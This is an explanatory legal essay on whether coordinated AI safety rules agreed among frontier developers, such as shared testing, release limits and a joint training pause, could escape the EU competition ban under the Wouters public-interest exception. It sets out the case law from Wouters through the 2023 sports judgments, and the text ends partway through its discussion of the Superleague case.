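# Can AI Safety Rules Fall Outside Article 101(1)? The Public-Interest Exception in EU Competition Law

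## What does Article 101 prohibit, and how can an agreement fall outside it?

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule against cartels and other agreements that restrict competition between companies. Article 101(1) prohibits these agreements, and Article 101(3) lifts the prohibition for those whose benefits meet four conditions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has developed another exception that is not in the Treaty. Since *Wouters*, a 2002 judgment about Dutch lawyers, an agreement can fall outside Article 101(1) if it pursues a legitimate public-interest objective by necessary and proportionate means. The Court narrowed this Wouters exception in December 2023 and applied it again in three football cases in 2026. No court has decided whether it could cover safety rules that AI companies agree among themselves.

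That question became pressing on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI developers to make their models more capable at a slower pace so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and conceded that some of this coordination was "legally challenging". He wanted the US government to mediate the talks, or at least to permit them with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

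Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Their proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US counterpart of Article 101(1). They want treble damages and an injunction, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They do not mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported, but they object to rivals acting together. The Indian Express explained the distinction with four carmakers, who are still competing if each decides to add a safety feature before the next model, but not if they agree to build no faster cars for a few years. SpaceXAI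 tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, as Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported in October. By mid-November a judge had refused to let it split off, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, an idea Anthropic had recently raised. The US law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a pacing agreement as a plain restriction of output, which a safety justification would be unlikely to save. The firm cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that cheap bids lead to dangerous structures. The US Supreme Court rejected this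 defence, which amounted to arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

EU law may have more room for such a defence, because *Wouters* accepted something fairly close to it. Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* examines Amodei's proposal under Article 101 and concludes that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible, provided they do not make it harder for other companies to enter the market or expand in it. The paper distinguishes such talks from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents.

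### Three example rules

Whether a rule is lawful depends heavily on its terms, and the September proposals had few, so the examples here are three invented rules. Suppose that five frontier AI developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) all sell in the EU and together make most of the sales of such models there. They belong to an industry body, the Developers' Association, which owns a test called the Intrusion Test. In this test, evaluators have a model try to break into 100 simulated company networks without human help, and count how many it breaks into.

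| Rule | What the five developers must do | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | Run the Intrusion Test with an outside evaluator present, and publish the score 30 days before release | Every new frontier model | Indefinite |
| Release limit | Hold the model back from release | The model breaks into 20 or more networks | Until an outside evaluator confirms that safeguards stop users from turning the model on real networks |
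| Joint pause | Train no model with more computing power than the largest each has already trained | Any one developer's model breaks into 60 or more networks | Twelve months, for all five |

Under the testing rule, a developer may release its model even if it scores terribly. The release limit restricts only a developer whose own model crosses the threshold. The joint pause affects competition the most because, once one model crosses the threshold, it binds every developer, including those whose models are nowhere near it.

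The terms are close to ones under discussion. Holland & Knight describes "capability checkpoints", under which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate must pass set certifications before its developer continues. The firm also lists computing power among the ingredients that developers might agree to limit. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of September and undertook to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The testing rule is roughly what such meetings might produce. The joint pause, kept here as the hardest case, goes beyond what Amodei wants. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

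### Whose conduct counts, and what counts as an agreement

Article 101(1) applies to undertakings, which the Court defined in *Höfner and Elser* (1991) as entities engaged in an economic activity, regardless of their legal form or how they are financed. Economic activity means offering goods or services on a market. A public benefit corporation like Anthropic is an undertaking, and so is a football club or a self-employed lawyer. A public authority is not an undertaking when it polices airspace. Companies under common control usually form a single undertaking, so Google and Google DeepMind cannot infringe Article 101 by agreeing with each other.

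The Treaty also covers associations of undertakings, which are bodies that bring together companies or professionals active on a market. Trade associations, bar associations and sports federations are the usual examples. Without this category, companies could avoid the prohibition by acting through an association. The Developers' Association would belong to this category even if it sold nothing itself.

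Coordination comes in three legal forms, and the borders between them matter little in practice because Article 101(1) prohibits all of them.

An *agreement* exists once undertakings share an intention to behave on the market in a particular way. It need not be signed or legally binding. In 1970 the Court upheld the Commission's case against quinine makers who had relied on a gentlemen's agreement. The White House accord is not legally enforceable either, but that alone would not put it outside Article 101.

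A *decision* is an act by which an association steers its members. The obvious example is its rulebook, and the testing rule would be a decision. A recommendation can be one too. In 1987 the Court treated a German insurers' association's advice to raise fire-insurance premiums as a decision, even though the association had labelled it non-binding, because the association intended to coordinate what its members charged.

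In the *Dyestuffs* cases of 1972, the Court described a *concerted practice* as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. A company that privately tells a rival its plans for next year may have done enough to meet this definition, but it may lawfully watch its rivals and react to what they do.

The events of September 2026 are hard to place on either side of that border. Stan notes that the plaintiffs in *Buist* have no internal documents and no confidential witnesses, and that they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". European courts are wary of that kind of evidence. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the Court held that producers did not infringe Article 101 merely by announcing their prices to customers in advance, because none of them could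 be sure how the others would respond. Altman's post backing Amodei could likewise be a statement of what OpenAI had decided for itself. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, which a company can do alone. It seems more awkward for the companies that, within days, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. A European authority would start by looking at that direct contact, though contact about safety methods is very different from an agreement to slow down.

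The coordination must also be capable of affecting trade between EU countries. Five developers that sell the same service across the EU would easily meet this condition. The location of the companies' headquarters makes no difference if they carry out the agreement in the EU, as the Court held in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* judgment.

### Restriction by object and by effect

Coordination infringes Article 101(1) only if its object or effect is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. The Court has treated object and effect as alternatives since *Société Technique Minière* (1966).

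A restriction by object is an agreement that is by its nature harmful enough to competition that no one has to examine its effects. Price-fixing between rivals is the standard example. Good intentions generally do not take an agreement out of this category.

A restriction by effect is an agreement that is unlawful only if an authority or claimant shows that it restricts competition, actually or potentially, compared with its absence. To show this, they must define the market, measure the companies' strength in it and work out what would have happened without the rule. For the release limit, the question is whether the developer would have released its dangerous model anyway. If every developer would have held such a model back for its own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or customer backlash, the agreement changed little. The effect must also be appreciable. Under a 2014 notice, the Commission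 generally does not pursue agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 10 per cent, unless the restriction is one by object. The five developers would be far above that threshold.

Article 101(1) gives examples of the agreements it prohibits, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint pause limits technical development on any reading. The list shows that competition law covers more than prices, but whether a particular agreement is a restriction by object also depends on the agreement's aims and context.

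### What follows from an infringement, and who decides

Under Article 101(2), a prohibited agreement is void. If the offending clauses can be removed and the agreement still makes sense, the remaining clauses stay in force. For safety rules, losing enforceability may matter more than any fine. Suppose one of the five developers resumes training in the fourth month of the joint pause. If the pause infringes Article 101(1) and no exemption applies, the other four cannot enforce it in court and must rely on trust among rivals, as each of them knows from the day it signs.

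The European Commission can fine an undertaking up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. If an association's infringement relates to its members' business, the ceiling rises to 10 per cent of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market. Anyone harmed by the infringement can also claim compensation in a national court, a right that the Court recognised in *Courage v Crehan* (2001) and that a 2014 directive set out in more detail. European claimants recover their loss with interest, but the directive rules out overcompensation, so they cannot claim the treble damages that the *Buist* plaintiffs want.

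The Commission enforces Article 101 by investigating and adopting decisions, which companies can challenge before the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, before the Court of Justice. National competition authorities also enforce it in their own countries. National courts apply it in damages claims and contract disputes, and a court that is unsure what the Treaty means can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. The Court of Justice then interprets the law, and the national court applies it to the facts. Much of the case law on the Wouters exception comes from preliminary rulings, so the Court has often explained the test without saying whether the rule in dispute passed it.

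None of these bodies grants waivers of the kind Amodei asked for in Washington. Until 2004 companies could notify an agreement to the Commission to ask for an individual exemption. Regulation 1/2003 ended that system, and Constantin concluded that Europe therefore "has no waiver to grant". That is nearly right, but the regulation still lets the Commission declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. The Commission never did so in the regulation's first twenty years. According to Perlman (2026), in *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's competition chief said in September 2026 that competition in AI mitigates risk. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement is lawful, and they find out whether they were right when somebody challenges it.

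### Five ways for a rule to escape

A company can make five arguments in defence of a safety rule. The rule falls outside Article 101(1) if any of the first four succeeds, whereas if only the fifth succeeds, it falls within Article 101(1) but is still lawful.

1. **No undertaking is involved.** The body that made the rule was exercising public authority, or was otherwise not acting as an economic operator or as an association of them.
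2. **No restriction exists.** The rule has no anticompetitive object and no appreciable effect on competition.
3. **The restraint is ancillary to a lawful transaction.** The transaction could not go ahead without it, and the restraint goes no further than the transaction needs.
4. **The Wouters exception applies.**
5. **The Article 101(3) exemption applies.**

The natural first defence of the testing rule is that it does not restrict competition. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to run documented adversarial tests, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. An agreement to do what the law requires restricts competition very little. The testing rule goes somewhat further, because it fixes one particular test, brings in an outside evaluator and adds a 30-day wait. An opponent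 would concentrate on these additions, since small developers might find the evaluator expensive and a month can be a long time in this market.

The ancillary route suits restraints that serve a larger transaction, such as the sale of a business. A buyer would not pay for a bakery if the seller could open another across the street, so a promise not to compete for a few years is lawful. In *MasterCard* (2014), the Court held that the main operation must be impossible without the restraint, not merely harder or less profitable. Developers who set up a joint safety laboratory could perhaps defend a confidentiality clause on this basis. The route does not suit a joint pause, which serves no larger transaction.

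That leaves the Wouters exception and the Article 101(3) exemption, and the choice between them decides what a developer has to prove.

To qualify under Article 101(3), an agreement must meet four conditions. It must improve the production or distribution of goods or promote technical or economic progress, and it must allow consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit. Its restrictions must be indispensable to these aims, and it must not make it possible for the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question. Under Regulation 1/2003, the authority or claimant who alleges an infringement must prove the breach of Article 101(1). The company that invokes Article 101(3) must prove that all four conditions are met, and the Court expects convincing arguments and evidence. The Commission has also issued block exemptions for whole categories of agreement,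 so that companies need not prove the conditions case by case. However, the block exemption for research and development was written for companies that do research together and not for rivals who agree to do less.

The condition on consumers is difficult for AI safety agreements to meet. Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 101(3), the benefits must at least make up for the harm to the consumers whom the restriction affects, in principle those in the same market. A joint pause that averts a wave of automated break-ins would help everyone with a bank account or a hospital appointment, whether or not they pay for a chatbot. Paying users, though, would get a year of slower improvement at the same price, which is the loss the *Buist* plaintiffs allege. How far benefits to everyone else may count is disputed. The condition protecting remaining competition is also a problem when nearly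 all the frontier companies join the pause. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, the French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position.

A developer relying on the Wouters exception must identify a legitimate objective in the public interest and show that the rule is a suitable, necessary and proportionate way of pursuing it. Unlike under Article 101(3), the developer does not have to show that consumers are better off overall or that the agreement promotes economic progress. The exception therefore suits a rule whose whole purpose is to protect people outside the market much better. Regulation 1/2003 does not specify who must prove that the exception applies, because judges created it rather than the legislature, but in practice the body that made the rule has to explain and support it. However, since December 2023 the Court has refused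 to apply the exception to restrictions by object, whereas any restriction, however serious, can in principle qualify under Article 101(3).

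## Where does the public-interest exception come from?

The Wouters exception comes from a 2002 case in which the Court of Justice sided with a professional body that had refused to let two Dutch lawyers go into partnership with accountants. In 2006 the Court applied the same reasoning in a case brought by two swimmers who had failed a doping test. Most of its later case law on public-interest rules under Article 101(1) goes back to these two judgments, which cite the article by its older numbers, 85 and 81.

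### The lawyers and the accountants

The European Court of Justice's *Wouters* (2002) judgment arose from two lawyers' plans to practise with accounting firms. In 1991 Mr Wouters, a member of the Amsterdam Bar, became a partner in the tax consultancy of Arthur Andersen, one of the few large firms that dominated accounting. Late in 1994 he told the Rotterdam Bar that he meant to enrol there and practise under the Andersen name. Mr Savelbergh planned to join a subsidiary of Price Waterhouse. The local Bars rejected both plans in July 1995.

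They relied on a regulation that the Bar of the Netherlands had adopted in 1993. It allowed lawyers to form partnerships only with other lawyers or with members of professions that the Bar had accredited. The Bar had accredited notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, but the regulation expressly barred partnerships with accountants. Mr Wouters's tax partners would have been acceptable on their own, but they were in partnership with Andersen's accountants.

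The two lawyers thought the Bar was only protecting its members from bigger rivals. They pointed out that its 1972 rules had been looser, and that it tightened them in 1991 when it received its first request for a partnership with an accountant. Accounting firms had grown very large by then, and the head of the Bar had compared such a partnership to the marriage of a mouse and an elephant.

The Amsterdam District Court dismissed their claims in 1997. It thought competition law did not apply to the Bar, because a statute had created the Bar as a public body to serve the public interest. The Court of Justice disagreed. Lawyers charge fees and bear their own losses, so they are undertakings. The Bar's governing bodies were made up only of lawyers and elected only by lawyers, and the statute only required them to make rules for the proper practice of the profession. The Bar was therefore an association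 of undertakings. Its rules would have counted as State measures if the Netherlands had defined the public-interest criteria itself and kept the power to make the final decision.

The Court also found that the ban restricted competition. Business clients often need a lawyer and an accountant on the same matter, and a joint firm could serve them in one place, offer new services and perhaps charge less. The ban was therefore liable to limit production and technical development, and a joint pause on AI training would engage the same part of Article 101(1). The Luxembourg Government had argued that the ban helped competition by stopping a few giant firms from taking over the legal market. The Court took this seriously but answered that less extreme measures could have kept the market competitive. The Bar had instead forbidden every partnership with accountants, whatever the firms' size.

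The Court's reasoning had gone against the Bar until paragraph 97, where it held that not every decision restricting the freedom of action of companies falls within Article 101(1). A court must first consider the decision's overall context and objectives. Here the objectives concerned the organisation, qualifications, ethics, supervision and liability of lawyers, and served to protect clients and the sound administration of justice. The court must then ask whether the restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those objectives.

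Applying this to the ban, the Court compared the duties of the two professions. A Dutch lawyer had to act independently and only in the client's interest, avoid conflicts of interest and keep strict professional secrecy. A Dutch accountant had to examine a client's accounts and give outsiders an opinion on whether they were reliable, and was not under a comparable duty of secrecy. Suppose a company tells its lawyer in confidence that it will probably lose a large lawsuit. The lawyer must keep quiet, while an auditor in the same firm needs exactly this information to judge whether the accounts understate what the company owes. (Less than a month after the judgment, US prosecutors indicted Andersen over the destruction of papers about Enron, a client to which it had sold both audits and advice.)

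The Court concluded that the ban did not infringe Article 101(1), and its review was very lenient. It decided only that the Bar "could reasonably have considered" the ban necessary, which is a much easier test to satisfy than whether the ban was necessary. It did not ask for an example of a lawyer whose independence had suffered in such a partnership. It also gave no weight to the possibility that other EU countries allowed these partnerships, because each country could regulate its lawyers in its own way.

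The Bar already used a milder measure for other professions. It required lawyers in partnership with accredited professions to keep separate files and archives, and a register of every document they showed to their partners. The Court describes these rules in its account of the facts but never asks why they would not have been enough for accountants. Perhaps separate filing does not help when one partner has a duty to report and the other a duty to keep silent, but the Court left that judgment to the Bar.

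The idea that a restriction can escape Article 101(1) because of its purpose had some precedent before *Wouters*. In *Gøttrup-Klim* (1994), which the Court cited in *Wouters*, it allowed a Danish farmers' purchasing cooperative to forbid its members from joining rival cooperatives, as far as this was necessary for the cooperative to function properly. In *Albany* (1999), it held that collective agreements in which employers and unions seek better working conditions fall outside the prohibition because of their nature and purpose.

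### The swimmers

The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006) showed that *Wouters* was not limited to lawyers. *Beyond the European Community Treaty Provisions* (Van Uytsel, 2009) recounts that some competition scholars had probably hoped *Wouters* was a one-off.

David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen were professional long-distance swimmers. On 31 January 1999 they finished first and second in a World Cup event at Salvador de Bahia in Brazil, and both tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. Because the human body can produce a little nandrolone, laboratories treated a man's result as doping only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina's sample contained 9.7 and Majcen's 3.9. The International Swimming Federation suspended them for four years.

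In January 2000 new experiments showed that eating certain foods, such as boar meat, can push the body's own production above the limit. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which had upheld the suspensions, reconsidered the case and cut them to two years. The swimmers then complained to the European Commission. They argued that the limit was a concerted practice between the International Olympic Committee (IOC) and its 27 accredited laboratories, had no scientific basis, and excluded innocent athletes from their work.

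The Commission applied the *Wouters* reasoning and rejected the complaint. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, also ruled against the swimmers, but on a broader ground. It held that anti-doping rules were purely sporting, had nothing to do with economic activity, and so fell outside competition law altogether. It took this idea from older cases on the free movement of workers and services, in which the Court of Justice had not applied those freedoms to rules such as those on the composition of national teams.

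The Court of Justice held that this was an error of law. The sporting nature of a rule does not take the athlete, or the body that made the rule, outside the scope of the Treaty. Even if a rule does not restrict free movement, a court still has to check each condition of competition law: whether the rule comes from an undertaking, restricts competition and affects trade between EU countries. A court would have to do the same if a Developers' Association called its release limit purely a safety rule.

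The Court decided the case itself instead of sending it back. It repeated paragraph 97 of *Wouters* and added that the restrictive effects must also be proportionate to the objectives. Nobody disputed that the rules aimed to combat doping so that sport would be fair, which included protecting athletes' health and equal chances. A ban on doping needs penalties to enforce it, so the Court regarded the penalties' effect on athletes' freedom as inherent in the rules. The swimmers argued that the IOC was also protecting its own economic interests, and that this explained why its rules went too far. The Court responded by examining whether the rules did go too far, either by setting the threshold badly or by punishing too severely.

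The Court assessed the threshold against the science as it stood in 1999. In all the studies then published, the average amount the body produced naturally was 20 times lower than the threshold, and the highest amount was nearly a third lower. An expert had warned about boar meat as early as 1993, but most scientists had not confirmed the risk at the time, and the Court held that later experiments could not make the Commission's decision unlawful. The swimmers, who lost the case, also never said what the threshold should have been or argued that the penalties were excessive.

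This review was closer than the one the Dutch Bar had received, and it considered actual figures. It was still lenient, partly because the Court was reviewing a Commission decision, so the swimmers had to show that the Commission had made a manifest error. A claimant suing the IOC directly in a national court would not have had to show this. The release limit would raise the same kind of question as the nandrolone limit. The developers would have to explain why they chose 20 networks out of 100, given what was known at the time.

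The judgment matters to AI companies mainly because the Court extended the exception to a private body. The Dutch parliament had created the Bar and given it power to make binding rules, but no legislature had given the IOC such power. The swimmers complained that the Commission had treated the two situations as alike, but the Court dismissed the complaint in a single paragraph because they gave no detail to support it. The Court therefore did not explain why the exception should cover private sports bodies, or how much further it could go.

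### The three-step test today

The European Court of Justice's current wording of the exception is in paragraph 36 of *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG, MVI Management GmbH, DC v Deutscher Fußball-Bund*, a July 2026 judgment about the German football federation's rules on players' agents. The exception has three steps, and most of their content comes from the two older cases.

| Step | What the court must ask | Where it comes from |
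|---|---|---|
| Legitimate objective | Does the rule pursue one or more public-interest objectives that are not in themselves anticompetitive? | Paragraph 97 of *Wouters*, on context and objectives |
| Necessary means | Are the specific means genuinely necessary for that purpose? | Paragraphs 107 to 110 of *Wouters*, where a reasonable belief in necessity was enough |
| Limited effect | If the means inherently restrict competition, at least potentially, does the effect stay within what is necessary, in particular by not eliminating all competition? | "Inherent" from paragraph 97 of *Wouters*; the limit from *Gøttrup-Klim*, through *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*; the words on eliminating competition from December 2023 |

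The release limit's objective would be to prevent automated break-ins, and its means would be holding a dangerous model back. The inherent effect is that customers wait for the model and rivals face one fewer competitor in the meantime. A court would ask whether any other measure, such as releasing the model only to vetted users, would work as well with less harm to competition.

The Court describes the test as settled case law, but the new formula omits the phrase about what the rule-maker could reasonably have considered, which decided *Wouters*. *ROGON* requires the means to be strictly necessary and proportionate. This means that they must be appropriate for attaining the objective, no less restrictive measure may be equally effective, and the harm to competition must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Dutch Bar would find this test harder to meet, because it would have to address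 the separate files and the register.

The wording on eliminating all competition has a different source. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* traces it to the *Superleague* judgment of December 2023, which also ruled that the exception cannot cover restrictions by object. The post observes that the wording resembles the fourth condition of Article 101(3), on preserving some competition.

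### What kind of exception is it?

The Court has never explained the legal idea behind the exception. Scholars have offered three main accounts, which differ on who can use it.

Competition Bulletin's *Anticompetitive behaviour by professional regulators* (2013) reports that some lawyers read *Wouters* as importing the US rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against the harm it does. If they were right, any group of companies could use the exception, because courts would weigh the agreement's effects regardless of who made it. AI developers could then rely on it for a pause they had agreed among themselves.

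The comparison with the American rule of reason is limited, because that rule counts only effects on competition. Engineers failed to defend their ban on competitive bidding in 1978 for this reason. Lawyers' independence and a safer internet are not benefits to competition, so a true rule of reason would have condemned the Dutch ban and would be of little use to AI developers. The General Court had also refused to weigh pro- and anticompetitive effects under Article 101(1) in *Métropole télévision* (2001), holding that this belongs in Article 101(3).

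Richard Whish, who wrote a standard textbook on competition law, prefers to explain the exception by starting from ordinary ancillary restraints, such as a seller's promise not to compete with the buyer of a business. He argues that the restriction in *Wouters* served a regulatory function instead of a commercial deal, and calls this regulatory ancillarity. The Bar's lawful task was to regulate the legal profession, and the ban on partnerships with accountants was ancillary to that task.

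The Court's own citations give some support for this. Van Uytsel objects that the Court did not refer to its earlier cases on ancillary restraints when it decided *Wouters*. But it did cite paragraph 35 of *Gøttrup-Klim*, and in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014) the European Court of Justice listed the same paragraph among its authorities for the ordinary ancillary-restraints doctrine. The cooperative case therefore seems to be a source of both that doctrine and the *Wouters* exception.

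The difficulty is that the ordinary doctrine is strict. MasterCard's member banks applied a common fee to card payments between them, which MasterCard defended as necessary to its payment system. The fee failed the doctrine's impossibility test because the system could run without it, and the Dutch ban would fail too. The textbook authors Alison Jones and Brenda Sufrin, whom Van Uytsel quotes, point out that other countries permitted partnerships between lawyers and accountants, so a Bar can evidently regulate lawyers without forbidding such partnerships. They add that the Court appears to have weighed the restriction against the worth of its aims, which is not part of the ordinary doctrine.

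The two doctrines also differ in what the main operation may be. Under the ordinary doctrine, it must be neutral or positive for competition, like a card payment system or the sale of a business. Under the Wouters exception, the objective must be in the public interest and not itself anticompetitive, but it need not be commercial. One can therefore at least argue that the exception covers a joint pause, which serves no transaction.

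If regulatory ancillarity is the right account, the exception applies to bodies that regulate, but it is unclear how official they must be. Van Uytsel reports that Whish looked for some public element, which the Bar had from its statute and the IOC perhaps from its standing in public international law. But the Commission had already applied the *Wouters* reasoning to a rule of UEFA, the purely private body that governs European football. The rule stopped one owner from controlling two clubs in the same competition. A Developers' Association with a rulebook, outside evaluators and penalties could argue that it performs a regulatory function, even though it assigned itself that function. Five rivals who merely agree to stop training would find it hard to identify a regulation to which their pause is ancillary.

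Pablo Ibáñez Colomo also treats the doctrine as a form of ancillarity, in Chillin'Competition's *Legitimate aims and restrictions by object (I)* (2024), but he emphasizes the aim. In his view, a restraint that is necessary for a legitimate regulatory goal has that goal as its object. He draws a comparison with the societies that collect royalties for musicians, which necessarily set prices jointly. The Court accepted in *Tournier* (1989) that their contracts with users do not restrict competition unless they exceed what is needed to protect the members' rights. His version depends less on who makes the rule, so it would be more favourable to companies without official standing, provided they could prove necessity.

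The remaining account, and in my reading of the judgments the best supported, is that the Court borrowed the exception from the law on free movement within the EU. The Court had created an exception to that law in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). Germany required certain liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur with between 15 and 20 per cent. The rule applied equally to German and French drinks, and the Treaty's written exceptions did not suit rules of that sort. The Court held that such a rule is acceptable if it is necessary to satisfy "mandatory requirements", such as public health or consumer protection. It found the German rule unnecessary because a label could show customers what they were buying.

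*Wouters* often refers to free-movement law. The Court supported both the central step in paragraph 97 and its point about less restrictive means by citing *Reisebüro Broede* (1996), a case about a German law that reserved debt recovery in court to lawyers. At the end of *Wouters*, the Court held that if the ban also restricted free movement, the same reasons would justify that restriction. The present three-step test, which covers appropriateness and milder alternatives, closely resembles the one judges apply to national laws under *Cassis de Dijon*.

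Van Uytsel also explains why the Court would want to borrow the exception. Since *Walrave* (1974), the Court has applied the free-movement rules to private bodies that regulate work collectively, such as sports federations, because they can create the same barriers as a state. In *Bosman* (1995), it added that these bodies may defend their rules on public-interest grounds, as states do. Without a matching exception in competition law, a federation could successfully defend a rule under free-movement law but lose under competition law, even if it gave the same reasons.

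On this account, the exception covers bodies whose power over a field works like a public authority's, whether or not a statute gave it to them. A federation that decides who may compete has this kind of power. The Developers' Association would have it only if a company could not realistically sell frontier models without following its rules. Van Uytsel nevertheless thinks the Court could extend the reasoning to private agreements on matters such as environmental protection.

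In free-movement law, member states can use mandatory requirements to justify national rules only where the EU has not fully legislated on the matter, and in *Wouters* the Court noted that there were no specific EU rules on the legal profession. This limit could hurt AI developers, because the AI Act of 2024 contains rules on frontier models. If the exception exists to fill gaps in legislation, an opponent could argue that the Act has filled the gap, at least for testing. The developers could reply that the Act does not address a joint pause and sets only minimum requirements. No court has ruled on either argument.

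### Should public-interest aims count only under Article 101(3)?

Some lawyers think the Court should never have created the exception, because Article 101(3) already provides a way to allow restrictive agreements that deserve to be lawful. Competition Bulletin calls the *Wouters* exception an unwritten exemption that conflicts with the express wording of Article 101(1). Van Uytsel lists cases in which the Commission considered employment, pollution and consumer safety under Article 101(3), and in 1996 the General Court confirmed that the Commission could rely on the public interest when granting an exemption.

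In 2002 only the Commission could grant an exemption under what is now Article 101(3), so the Dutch Council of State could not have exempted the ban even if it met all the conditions. Whish thinks this explains the judgment. But national courts gained that power in 2004, and the Court could have dropped the exception then if it had been only a stopgap. Instead the Court has kept it ever since, including in a 2013 case about training for Portuguese accountants, in which the rule failed the test.

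A better reply is that Article 101(3) would have given the wrong answer. Its first condition requires an economic or technical improvement, and the Court had just found that partnerships between lawyers and accountants would bring clients a wider range of services and possibly lower costs. The ban gave up those benefits for another aim. Van Uytsel makes this point and contrasts the ban with the anti-doping rules, which arguably improve the product because spectators prefer clean sport. A release limit is closer to the Dutch ban because it stops customers from buying a model that many of them want, mainly to protect other people.

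Critics can still object that judges are badly placed to weigh competition against every other public goal. The Commission shares some of this worry, and its 2004 guidelines consider other goals under Article 101(3) only insofar as they fit the four conditions. But under the exception, judges only have to decide whether a particular rule serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, not rank safety against cheaper software in general. Judges across the EU have applied the same kind of test to national laws since *Cassis de Dijon*.

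## What did the judgments of December 2023 change?

On 21 December 2023 the Court of Justice decided three sports cases in its Grand Chamber, which hears the most important disputes. In all three it set out the Wouters exception in the wording it later repeated in *ROGON*, and added that the exception does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object. Such agreements can escape the prohibition only through the Article 101(3) exemption. Developers who want to defend a joint pause as a public-interest measure must therefore first show that it is not a restriction by object.

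### The skaters and the lifetime ban

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023) began with a complaint to the Commission in June 2014 by two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt. The International Skating Union (ISU) is the only skating federation the International Olympic Committee recognises. It writes the sport's rules and also earns money by organising World Cups and championships.

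Anyone else who wanted to hold an international skating event needed the ISU's permission. An outside organiser had to apply six months ahead and submit a business plan, a budget and details of the prizes and television coverage, while a national member federation could apply three months ahead. Under the 2014 rules, a skater who took part in an unauthorised event faced a lifetime ban from all ISU competitions. One stated purpose of those rules was to protect the ISU's "economic and other interests". In 2016 the ISU dropped that phrase and allowed milder penalties, such as a warning.

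The ISU had refused to authorise an event that a private company planned to hold in Dubai, saying that it wanted to keep betting out of the sport. The Commission replied that the ISU had known no betting was planned. In 2017 the Commission decided that the ISU's rules restricted competition by object and by effect, and ordered the ISU to change them, but did not fine it. In 2020 the General Court upheld the finding that they restricted competition, but only by object.

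The Court of Justice agreed. The ISU had a conflict of interest because it sold competitions and also decided whether anyone else could sell them. Its rules set no clear criteria for granting permission and did not ensure that penalties were proportionate. It could therefore shut out an equally good rival organiser, and skaters and viewers would lose the event. The Commission did not have to prove that the ISU had actually misused this power, since the rules made misuse possible. The Court held that a legitimate aim, even a proven one, was irrelevant to rules that restricted competition by object, so the dispute about betting made no difference.

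The skaters also won a point they had lost in the General Court. The ISU required athletes to take disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, whose awards only the Swiss Federal Supreme Court could review, and that court does not apply EU competition law. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had been right to treat this arrangement as reinforcing the infringement.

### The breakaway football league

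The Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Superleague Company* (2023), usually called *Superleague*, concerned a plan by twelve football clubs, including Real Madrid, Juventus and Liverpool, to start a new European competition. It would have 12 to 15 permanent members and some further places for clubs that qualified. JP Morgan agreed to lend up to about 4 billion euros. The project could go ahead only if football's governing bodies recognised it or a court or public authority protected the clubs from expulsion.

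FIFA, which governs football worldwide, and UEFA required prior approval for any such competition. In January 2021 they announced that any club or player who took part would be excluded from FIFA and UEFA tournaments. In April UEFA and several national associations added that the clubs would lose their places in domestic leagues, and that their players might be unable to play for their countries. The clubs' company sued in Madrid. The commercial court there ordered FIFA and UEFA not to obstruct the project while the case continued, and asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling.

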